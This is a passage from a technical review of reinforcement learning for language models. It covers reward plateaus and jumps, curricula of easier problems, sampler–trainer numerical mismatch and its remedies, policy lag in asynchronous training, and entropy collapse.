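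When trained on a mixture of all lengths from 3 to 9 digits, the smaller model learned one length after another, and its accuracy on the longest rose above zero. When trained on only 3, 6 and 9 digits, it went through a long plateau and never learned the 9-digit problems. These problems made up a third of that mixture, compared with a seventh of the mixture of all lengths, so a shortage of them does not explain the failure. The larger model showed the same contrast between a mixture of 4, 6 and 10 digits and one of 4, 10 and 18 digits, although the longest problems in these two mixtures also differed in length.

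### Programming puzzles with a success rate of zero

*RL Grokking Recipe* gives the clearest examples of a jump in full-sized language models, but it uses "grokking" in a different sense from the original. The word originally described a model that reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training examples long before it does well on new ones (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In the reinforcement learning runs, the training reward itself is flat before the jump, so explanations of the original phenomenon may not apply.

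The main experiment used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen it before. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, a program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles when given 128 attempts at each.

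GRPO made no progress when only fully correct programs earned a reward. The team then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. The team continued training that model with the original all-or-nothing reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to almost 100%.

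Training with partial credit got the model to write an occasional correct program, and the all-or-nothing reward then made correct programs common. The researchers describe the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. Their data also fit a slower process, in which the model could have been reinforcing a rare strategy for many steps before the curve visibly rose. Each step used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.5% would mean about four correct programs per step.

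The larger Nemotron model showed the same pattern on these puzzles. On the bouncing-ball simulations, the Qwen model solved some problems from the start and needed no partial credit, and its success rate jumped to about 70% around step 200. The run that collapsed after its jump was on REGEX, another family of pattern-matching puzzles. The runs had no KL penalty, and the researchers recommend stabilising such runs or stopping them early. They do not identify the cause of the collapse. All the runs used the same seed, so they do not show how much the timing of a jump varies by chance.

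Partial credit does not always work. On PREPEND, a harder task family, the share of test cases passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

### Which easier problems help

The team also tried to replace partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. After some basic puzzles, the model trained on one of two about equally hard families, either REGEX or COMPR, which involves comparing binary numbers. The model almost completely mastered HAS after practice on REGEX, which also involves finding patterns, but its success rate stayed low after practice on COMPR. The theorem orders problems only by length, so it cannot distinguish these two cases.

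Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found something similar with a different task. Their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. When the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never found the path during training. All four algorithms they tried failed, including two that reward individual steps and one that encourages varied answers.

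The two step-reward methods estimate the value of a step by finishing the solution several times and counting successes. When every attempt fails, every step gets a value of zero, so the dense reward provides no more signal than the original. The test cases in the programming puzzles avoid this problem because a program can pass some of them without being fully correct. Prakash and Buvanesh also let stronger models finish the solutions, which produced nonzero step rewards about half the time, but the trained model often degenerated into repeating characters.

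Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes worked without any change to the algorithm. Graphs with two long branches did not help, because the model learned to check only two branches before answering. Nor did graphs with five very short branches, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. A mixture of all the graph types also worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which easy problems will help the model learn the right method.

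### Gains at the edge of competence

Commercial models learn from mostly undisclosed text, so outsiders rarely know which skills a model had before reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. Pretraining, the initial text-prediction stage, used problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, the resulting model could solve nearly all such problems, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

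The researchers then ran GRPO on four ranges of difficulty. The reward levelled off with little learning on the easiest range (7 to 10 operations) and the hardest (17 to 20), but rose substantially on 9 to 12 and 11 to 14. Training on 11 to 14 operations also improved pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20, which the original model almost never solved. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, every version of the training improved pass@1 but none improved pass@128. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning adds most at the *edge of competence*, on problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves when given many attempts. Studies that test different difficulties can therefore reach opposite answers in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

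Pretraining affects where the edge lies. In another experiment, the pretraining data included problems of every length about animals in a zoo, but only 2-operation problems about teachers in a school. When the school problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning on both settings did not transfer the skills for longer problems to the school setting. At 1%, the skills transferred, even to problems with 20 operations. A plateau can therefore occur because the model lacks a basic skill. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the model performs the basic skill perfectly.

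Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, an extra stage of text prediction on problems close to those used later for reinforcement learning. With total computation fixed, pass@1 was highest on problems with 11 to 14 operations when 80% went to mid-training, and on problems with 15 to 20 operations when 80% went to reinforcement learning. With more total computation, reinforcement learning alone gave the best pass@128 on those hardest problems.

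Some developers already select problems this way. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes using the current version of an 8-billion-parameter model to filter its training problems again between major stages. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on competition mathematics. They used 256 attempts per problem to find problems near the edge of what each model could solve. They then trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems and ran GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The method combines problem selection with outside solutions, so the comparison does not show how much the selection contributed.

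### When steady progress looks like a jump

Accuracy can plateau and then jump even without a gap in difficulty. If the model solves a single problem with probability $p$, then by the covariance rule the natural policy gradient raises $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ rise by the same amount at every step. Going from 0.01% to 1% therefore takes about as long as going from 1% to 50%, but the first half looks flat on a plot of accuracy.

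The ordinary gradient, under which accuracy $p$ grows at a rate of $p^2(1-p)^2$, makes the jump sharper. A model that climbs from 0.01% accuracy to 50% spends about 99% of that time below 1%. The log-odds also speed up during the climb, so the jump is not just an effect of the plot's scale, although the same equation applies before and during it.

The shape of a reward curve therefore cannot show which explanation is right. Plotting the Manufactoria run's success rate on a logarithmic scale would help. A steady rise during the 450 flat steps would suggest gradual reinforcement, while a flat line followed by a break would suggest a discovery.

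Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that models can improve in ways accuracy does not always show. They measured the log-probability their models assigned to correct solutions before and after reinforcement learning. It increased at every difficulty, and the increase shrank gradually with distance from the training range. But measurements at only two points in time do not show steady improvement during a plateau.

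The choice between probability and log-probability also matters when either is used as the reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares rewards based on the probability a model gives to the reference answer after its own reasoning. If that probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, a reward equal to the probability grows by only 0.000009, while one equal to its natural logarithm grows by 2.3. According to the paper, a model that starts with a probability near zero learns nothing from the probability reward.

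### Evidence from ordinary training data

Training sets for large models usually mix many subjects and difficulties, and average accuracy curves are often smooth, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mostly was. Accuracy on individual problems may still jump. If accuracy on each of 100 kinds of problem jumps from 0 to 100% at times spread evenly over 1,000 steps, average accuracy rises in an almost straight line.

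*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) looked only at factual questions that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. Average reward on them started near zero and rose steadily for OLMo, Llama and Qwen models. Zero successes in a large sample therefore need not lead to a visible plateau, at least for recalling facts, which takes few steps. But the reward is averaged over many questions, so the average could hide jumps on individual ones.

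*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports training a model on two sets of tasks that require code or annotations a program can formally verify. On DafnyBench, where the model could already complete many parts of the proofs, reward rose steadily from the start. On a harder repair task, the model initially produced verified solutions to 3.1% of held-out problems, and all the early learning signal came from partial credit. Both results fit the sparse-reward account.

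Rare success is not the only obstacle. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, followed mathematics problems that models initially solved less than 10% of the time. They trained each model three times and counted a problem as unlearned if its success rate was still below 10% at the end of all three runs, even though correct rollouts had appeared.

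| Share of the hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in all three runs | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearned despite correct rollouts | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct rollout in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The researchers then reused earlier correct rollouts so that every group had exactly one correct answer and seven wrong ones. The gap between the learned and unlearned problems remained, and larger groups, looser clipping and removing the KL penalty did not close it. On the unlearned problems, correct answers often followed incoherent or wrong reasoning, and the gradients from these problems had little in common with those from other problems. Similarly, in the implicit-curriculum theory, a model that cannot yet reliably solve long problems gets its few rewards on them mostly from lucky guesses, which teach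 it almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues also found that when they trained for longer, reward on some of the unlearned problems rose sharply but performance on separate validation problems fell. The model could have produced this pattern by memorising answers, so a jump in training reward is evidence of a new skill only if the model also improves on problems it has not trained on.

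## Single-factor experiments: numerical mismatch between the sampling and training software

The explanations of plateaus and jumps assume that each update uses rollouts written by the current model. But the program that writes the rollouts (the sampler) and the one that computes the update (the trainer) can compute different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. Researchers call this difference the *training-inference mismatch*, where inference means running a model to produce text. Many suspect that it causes training collapse. Engineers can test this directly by removing the mismatch and leaving the rest of a run unchanged.

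### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format that can represent 2 and 3 but nothing in between. Adding 0.5 and 0.5 and then 2 gives 3. Adding 0.5 and 2 first gives 2.5, which rounds to 2, and adding the other 0.5 gives 2 again. Reinforcement learning usually runs in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits, and each token's probability depends on billions of rounded operations.

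The sampler and the trainer add numbers in different orders because they handle tokens differently. The sampler generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes finished responses in large batches (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026, *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*). Each program also has its own kernels, the small routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the processor. Kernels split long sums into blocks, and in many of them the block size depends on the batch size. A token's probability can therefore depend on how many other responses the program is processing at the time. Developers increase the mismatch when they run the sampler at lower precision to save time.

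Mixture-of-experts models have an additional source of error. In these models, a router scores many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can swap them, so the token passes through different weights. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the differences between the two programs. In a dense model, which has no router, the differences were about as small as rounding would produce. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large, and these became more extreme when the two programs chose different experts at more layers.

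Some differences between the sampler and the trainer don't come from arithmetic. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several that careful engineering can remove. For example, the sampler may return probabilities that differ from the ones it used to draw the token, or the trainer may split the same text into different tokens.

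In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared the sampler's and trainer's token probabilities for one sentence that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote about an AIME problem. The probabilities were almost equal at most positions, but after "The problem states", the sampler's most likely token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon followed by line breaks.

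### How small differences add up

Let $\delta_t$ be the log-probability of token $t$ in the trainer minus its log-probability in the sampler. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the response's importance ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{trainer}}(y)}{p_{\text{sampler}}(y)} = \exp\Big(\sum_t \delta_t\Big)$$

Suppose the trainer's log-probability is 0.001 higher than the sampler's for every token of a 1,000-token response. The differences add up to 1, so the response is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as probable in the trainer as in the sampler, although each token's probability differs by only about 0.1%. For a 10,000-token response, the ratio would be about 22,000.

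This happens only if the differences lean in one direction. If each one is equally likely to be +0.001 or −0.001, they mostly cancel, and the ratio is typically within about 3% of 1 for 1,000 tokens and within about 10% for 10,000. Either way, GRPO's clipping would not take effect, because it applies to each token's ratio separately, and 1.001 is far inside the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

The policy gradient is an average over responses drawn with the trainer's probabilities. If the sampler's probabilities differ slightly, some responses are too common in the batch and others too rare. Multiplying each response's contribution by its importance ratio would correct the average exactly. But a few responses with very large ratios can dominate the update and make it very noisy, so practical corrections limit the ratios, which introduces some bias.

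### The reports of 2025

In 2025 Yao, Liu and colleagues reported that a standard sampler, vLLM, and a standard training library, FSDP, give different token probabilities at identical weights. They proposed multiplying each token's contribution by its importance ratio, capped at a maximum, and tested this on a dense 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *When Speed Kills Stability*, traced the gap to number formats and kernels, and argued for correcting whole responses instead of single tokens. Later that year Qi and colleagues recommended running both programs in FP16, which uses three more of its 16 bits for precision than BF16 does and so makes rounding errors about eight times smaller. According to Marek and Ryabinin, the switch greatly reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it.

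*Defeating the trainer-generator* uses a very simple task in which the best policy is to end the response immediately. A normal run reaches this policy within 100 steps, but using different precision in the trainer and the sampler was enough to prevent convergence.

These reports linked the mismatch to collapse but could not separate it from other causes. A correction that limits or discards tokens also changes the updates in other ways, and the mismatch might grow because the model is already failing for another reason.

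### Removing only the mismatch

Zhong and colleagues separated the two possibilities with VeXact, a sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code as the trainer, and its kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The team compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. They used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so there was no policy lag and no clipping that could hide the effect.

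The larger comparison used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, trained on the DAPO mathematics problems with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The run with the ordinary sampler improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with the matched sampler kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with the matched sampler.

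This is the clearest evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse, because nothing else differed between the runs. It does not show how often ordinary runs collapse, since the 30-billion-parameter comparison used one seed and all the training problems were mathematical. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) recounts a similar comparison, reported by the company Fireworks, for another large model, GLM-5.2. With the mismatch, clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. When the probabilities matched exactly, clipping discarded no tokens and the run remained stable.

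### Two ways GRPO fails

The old probability in GRPO's importance ratio can come from either the training or the sampling software. With *recomputation*, the trainer calculates it from the finished rollouts. With *bypass*, the trainer uses the probability the sampler recorded during generation. Zhong and colleagues tried both on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with four updates per batch.

| Run | Training reward |
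|---|---|
| Matched sampler | Stayed around 0.93 |
| Ordinary sampler, recomputation | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665 |
| Ordinary sampler, bypass | Fell to about 0.4 and did not drop to zero |

Matched runs also stayed stable with two other seeds and with a small Llama model, and they were more stable than the ordinary runs on the DAPO problems.

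Recomputation fails because both probabilities in the ratio come from the trainer, so the ratio starts at exactly 1 and omits the difference between the sampling and training software. Zhong and colleagues found that the resulting errors averaged differently for tokens with positive advantages than for those with negative ones, so they did not cancel out. The estimated KL divergence between the old and updated policies, a common warning signal, stayed close to that of the matched run for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

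Bypass puts the correct old probability in the ratio, but the update is still computed on the trainer's version of the model. A change that raises a token's probability in the trainer may not raise it in the sampler, which generates the next rollouts. To test this, the team recalculated the probabilities of past tokens after each update. In the first 10 steps of a run on grade-school word problems, 17.3% of tokens moved against their advantage, for example becoming less likely after appearing in a correct answer, compared with none when the sampler matched the trainer. Shared weights can also push a token the wrong way, but the matched result rules this out as the explanation. The measurement supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that the mechanism caused the later decline, because it covers only the start of a run on different problems.

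### What makes the mismatch grow

In many long runs, the mismatch grows even though the sampler receives the new weights after every step. Rounding alone should produce a mismatch that stays about the same size throughout a run. Two papers from February 2026 attribute the growth to the training process itself.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and blamed noisy updates for the collapse in its accuracy around step 300, just as the mismatch began to rise. The gradients were also growing, although they should shrink as a model learns to solve its training problems, and the team concluded that the gradients had become mostly noise. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ prevented the collapse and kept the mismatch small. For small steps, a tenfold cut slows expected progress tenfold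 but reduces the harm from noise a hundredfold, because progress is proportional to the learning rate and the harm is proportional to its square.

A low learning rate wastes time early in training, so the team looked for a signal of when to start lowering the rate. They chose response length, which jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. They also proved that the gradient error is at most proportional to the square of the response length. Halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps, down to a tenth of its initial value, prevented collapse in the 4-billion-parameter model, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed collapse. The team recommends setting the halving interval to about 1.8 times the step at which the length jumps, a rule based on two models.

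These results show that the size of the updates affects the mismatch, but they don't rule out the mismatch as a cause of the collapse. If the mismatch biases every update and the errors accumulate, smaller updates would also delay the collapse. In the VeXact comparison, removing the mismatch was enough to prevent the collapse without changing the learning rate.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, blame errors in how much weight each token gets. Suppose token $t$ should contribute $X_t$ to the objective, but the training program multiplies this by $\varphi_t$. The objective then changes by

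$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t X_t(\varphi_t - 1)\Big]$$

If the errors $\varphi_t-1$ average zero and are unrelated to $X_t$, this term is zero. Otherwise, training maximizes something in addition to the reward. The mismatch can cause errors that violate these conditions, and so can clipping, which sets the weight of some tokens to zero.

The team tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They started with group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025. The mismatch did not grow abnormally under GSPO. They then multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch began to grow, faster with larger multipliers, and the model's performance fell. Reducing the weight of these tokens also made the mismatch grow. Random multipliers with an average of 1 did not, which suggests that bias matters more than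 noise.

This experiment shows that a biased objective can make the mismatch grow, but it doesn't show that this happens in ordinary runs, where the evidence is less direct. With ordinary GRPO, the mismatch grew faster when the upper clipping limit was 1.2 than when it was 1.28, so stricter clipping may make the mismatch worse. The type of model also mattered. Over the same number of steps, the mismatch grew by 88% in the mixture-of-experts model and by 2% in a dense model with 7 billion parameters, although the two models trained on different problems.

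### Feedback between the sampler and the trainer

A small one-sided difference can also accumulate because the sampler is a copy of the model it helps to train. Suppose the trainer gives token A a probability of 0.50 and the sampler, because of a persistent error, gives it 0.52. Every response gets a reward of 1, and there is no baseline. The model has nothing to learn, but A appears slightly too often in the rollouts, so the update makes it more likely. The sampler then receives the new weights and adds the same error again, so A keeps becoming more likely.

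Marek and Ryabinin call this effect *drift*. If $g$ is the gradient of a token's log-probability in the trainer and $R$ is the reward or advantage, the average update at one position is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sampler}}[R\,g] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{sampler}}[R]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{sampler}}[g] + \text{Cov}_{\text{sampler}}(R,\,g)$$

The covariance is the useful part, since it depends on which tokens lead to higher rewards. The first term is the drift, which is zero if the two programs agree, because the average of $g$ over the trainer's own probabilities is always zero. GRPO's baseline reduces the drift but does not remove it. Advantages average to zero over a group of responses, but they tend to be positive after a promising start and negative after a mistake.

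*Score centering* removes the drift by subtracting the sampler's average $g$ from each token's $g$ (statisticians call $g$ the score). The sampler only has to record the probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens at each position, and the correction changed running time by less than 1%.

Marek and Ryabinin reduced the sampler's precision to make runs collapse quickly. These are the final training accuracies for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The cache stores the sampler's calculations for earlier text.

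| Sampler precision | No correction | Truncated importance weights | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 58% | About the same | About the same |
| 8-bit, with a 4-bit floating-point cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

In smaller runs with artificial errors in the sampler's weights, larger errors led to earlier collapse, as the drift account predicts. Marek and Ryabinin conclude that drift causes the instability. Their results support this for severe mismatch, but ordinary runs have a much smaller mismatch and may fail for other reasons.

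Li and colleagues showed in October 2026 that numerical differences and policy lag need different corrections. They had the trainer calculate one more probability, using the weights with which the sampler wrote the response. This splits the total difference exactly into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{trainer, new}}}{p_{\text{sampler, old}}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{trainer, new}}}{p_{\text{trainer, old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{trainer, old}}}{p_{\text{sampler, old}}}}_{\text{numerical difference}}$$

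With an 8-bit sampler, the numerical part stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training. When the sampler kept its initial weights, the policy-lag part grew about a hundredfold. Li and colleagues attribute this growth to feedback, in which the lag biases an update, the biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, and the lag increases. The numerical difference adds a similar bias at every step but does not increase itself.

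The best correction depended on which of the two kinds of mismatch was present. The next table gives test accuracy for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model after 40 training steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% when neither kind of mismatch was present.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler never updated |
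|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Each figure averages three runs tested on only 64 problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The failure of score centering with an outdated sampler is too large to be due to chance. Score centering removes the drift, but the remaining covariance still describes the old policy.

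### Where the accounts conflict

The studies first disagree on whether the numerical part of the mismatch grows. Li and colleagues found it constant, while Zhang's and Dong's teams saw it increase even when both programs had the same weights. Run length may explain this, since Li's runs lasted 40 steps and the growth in Zhang's became visible only around step 300. The numerical error may therefore be constant early in a run but not as the run approaches a collapse.

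It is also unclear how large a mismatch must be to cause harm. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, the 30-billion-parameter model trained for 800 steps with an 8-bit sampler and no correction. In the VeXact experiments, a closely related model with an ordinary sampler began to decline after step 280. Marek and Ryabinin argue that even a mild mismatch can destabilize training if the run is long enough. That explains why short runs often look healthy, but not why the run with the coarser sampler lasted longer. The two experiments used different starting models and training problems, and Marek and Ryabinin used much shorter responses. Zhang's bound on the gradient error makes response length a plausible reason, but nobody has varied only response length in this comparison.

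The evidence on FP16 is mixed as well. Qi and colleagues found that it stabilized training, but Zhang's 4-billion-parameter model collapsed in FP16 much as it had in BF16. The lower learning rate schedule prevented the collapse in both formats. Zhang's team takes this as evidence that precision is not the underlying problem. But FP16 still leaves some mismatch, so their result does not contradict the VeXact results, which came from training with no mismatch.

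Each team found a fix that fits its explanation, but a fix can work even if the explanation is wrong. If the mismatch biases the updates and biased updates increase the mismatch, breaking the cycle at any point will prevent a collapse. Smaller updates, corrected weights and matching kernels could then all work without showing where the cycle began. VeXact gives stronger evidence about the cause because it removes only the mismatch. It shows that the collapse in those runs depended on the mismatch, but the other explanations may still be right about what made the mismatch grow.

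### Remedies compared

*Truncated importance weights* multiply each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, up to a limit that is often 2. With that limit, a token with a ratio of 3 gets a weight of 2. *Masking* instead gives that token a weight of zero. Both methods limit the influence of extreme ratios but bring back some of the bias that exact weights would remove. In Zhang's experiments with the 4-billion-parameter model, truncation prevented the collapse but masking did not.

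*Calibrated weights* use a different limit for each token, because the same disagreement between the programs changes the ratio of their probabilities much more for an uncertain token than for a confident one. If a token's odds are three times as high in the trainer as in the sampler, the ratio is 2 when the trainer's probability is 0.5, but only 1.02 when it is 0.99. A fixed limit therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens. Yu and colleagues set the limit to $1+\lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability and $\lambda$ is a constant, so that the limit allows about the same change in the odds for every token. For very confident tokens, the margin $\lambda(1-p)$ becomes smaller than the rounding error in the recorded probabilities. Setting a minimum margin raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 34.8%.

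*Rejecting responses* removes any rollout whose total mismatch is too large. It catches responses in which many small differences add up, while truncation handles single tokens with large differences. Zhong and colleagues found that a run using both methods closely followed the VeXact run. Rejecting responses based on the difference between the two programs at the old weights worked better than using the full distance between the sampler and the updated model. The full distance includes changes that the model has learned, so rejecting on it also discards useful training data.

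*GSPO* gives every token in a response the same importance ratio, the geometric mean of the individual ratios:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is again the number of tokens in response $y_i$. Averaging makes $s_i$ vary far less than a single token's ratio, so the clipping limits are much tighter, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in Dong and colleagues' experiments. If an update multiplies every token's probability in a correct response by 1.001, GSPO stops reinforcing the whole response, while ordinary clipping would not affect any of its tokens. GSPO clipped between 8% and 15% of the data in these runs, compared with less than 0.4% for token-level clipping. Because GSPO clips either all of a response's tokens or none of them, clipping does not distort their relative weights.

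*Routing replay* is used with mixture-of-experts models. The sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. This removes mismatches in expert selection but not the rounding differences inside each expert.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance weights | Limits each token's ratio | Prevented collapse in Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter run, but failed with a very outdated sampler |
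| Response rejection with truncation | Also drops responses with a large total mismatch | Followed the matched run closely |
| GSPO | Uses one ratio per response | No abnormal growth of the mismatch in a 30-billion-parameter model |
| Routing replay | Makes both programs use the same experts | Removes router disagreements only |
| Calibrated weights | Tightens the limit for confident tokens | Best average among the methods tested, on three mixture-of-experts models and five mathematics benchmarks |
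| Score centering | Subtracts the drift | Best with very low sampler precision, poor with an outdated sampler |
| Learning-rate schedule | Shrinks updates after responses lengthen | Prevented collapse in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters |
| Exact kernel alignment | Makes the probabilities identical | Stable where the ordinary sampler led to collapse |

No study has compared all of these under the same conditions, so the table is not a ranking.

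Marek and Ryabinin argued in September 2026 that eliminating the mismatch completely was impractical because it would greatly slow down sampling. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* had shown that this was possible on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the vLLM developers made the sampling and training software give every sampled token the same probability on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far larger model, while generating only 8.7% fewer tokens per second. For models with kernels that support this exact match, removing the mismatch may now be easier than choosing and tuning a correction.

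### Policy lag and asynchronous training

Exact alignment does not remove policy lag, which can grow large in asynchronous training, where the sampler and trainer run at the same time. Importance weights can correct for the lag, but they become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one.

A useful measure of their reliability is the *effective sample size*. If $\rho$ is a token's importance ratio and the ratios average 1, the share of the batch that effectively counts is

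$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]}$$

If every ratio is 1, the share is 100%. If 1% of the tokens have a ratio of 11 and the rest have a ratio of 0.9, the share is about 50%, because a few tokens carry much of the weight. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, when the sampler was never updated, the share fell below 50% at step 11. From that step on, the run with truncated importance weights moved away from the comparison run with no lag, and by step 40 its accuracy had fallen to 0.5%, compared with 57.6% for the comparison run.

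Li and colleagues then centred the numerical difference, clipped the ratio caused by lag, and copied the new weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size fell below one half. Together, these corrections brought accuracy to 51.9%, and each run copied the weights only once in 40 steps. Without this copying, two of the three runs collapsed. The usual KL measurement did not reveal the problem because it used responses from the old sampler. The trained model had shifted towards tokens that the old sampler almost never chose, and reweighting cannot correct for tokens that are missing from the data.

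The clip's reference point also matters. Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO, the clipped method from which GRPO derives, did not collapse with an outdated sampler but did with a low-precision one. In experiments by Li and colleagues, PPO failed completely with an outdated sampler. They attribute the difference to the denominator of the ratio that PPO clips. Their version compared the current model with the trainer's weights just before the batch, so the ratio left out the lag that had built up earlier. A ratio measured from the sampler's weights includes that lag, so clipping can limit it.

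REINFORCE Zero, which researchers at NVIDIA and the company Inferact presented in November 2026, first removes the numerical difference and then corrects only for lag. Shen and colleagues write that importance ratios change smoothly as the weights move, while numerical errors cause fluctuations that reweighting does not fix. With aligned kernels, the method can use the full importance ratios, without clipping them or rejecting samples. Training remained stable for 20,000 updates. The method also learned with a lag of 64 updates on tool-use tasks, while the mathematics runs used lags of 2 and 8. Training steps ran 2.4 times as fast as in synchronous training with aligned kernels, which does not show how much faster the method is than other asynchronous systems. These figures come from the method's developers.

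Learning at a lag of 64 seems to conflict with Li's experiments, where importance weights became unreliable after 11 steps. Unlike Li's runs, REINFORCE Zero does not truncate its ratios, but the size of the updates may also matter. In Li's analysis, the harm from lag depends on the learning rate times the number of updates, so 64 small updates can change a model less than 11 large ones. The number of updates alone is therefore a poor way to compare asynchronous methods. Reporting the effective sample size as well would show how far the policy had moved.

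## Single-factor experiments: loss of randomness in the model's outputs

Even when the sampler and the trainer agree exactly, GRPO can only learn when rollouts differ, and rollouts become nearly identical when entropy collapses. Entropy tends to fall during training unless developers intervene. Researchers disagree about whether this fall stops a model from learning or is mostly a sign that it has already learned. The best evidence comes from experiments that raise or lower entropy while keeping the rest of the run the same.

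### How entropy and accuracy move together

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 base models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models were trained on mathematics and coding problems, without a KL penalty or any other measure to preserve entropy. In runs of 2,400 updates, on average 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 updates. After 800 updates, both changes were at least 93% complete.

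In each run, a simple curve fitted the two quantities closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

$R$ is accuracy on held-out problems, $H$ is the average entropy per token, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the training data. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, accuracy is 16% at an entropy of 1, 37% at 0.5, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. Entropy cannot go below zero, so accuracy on this curve cannot exceed $b - a$, and most of the gain comes well before entropy reaches zero.

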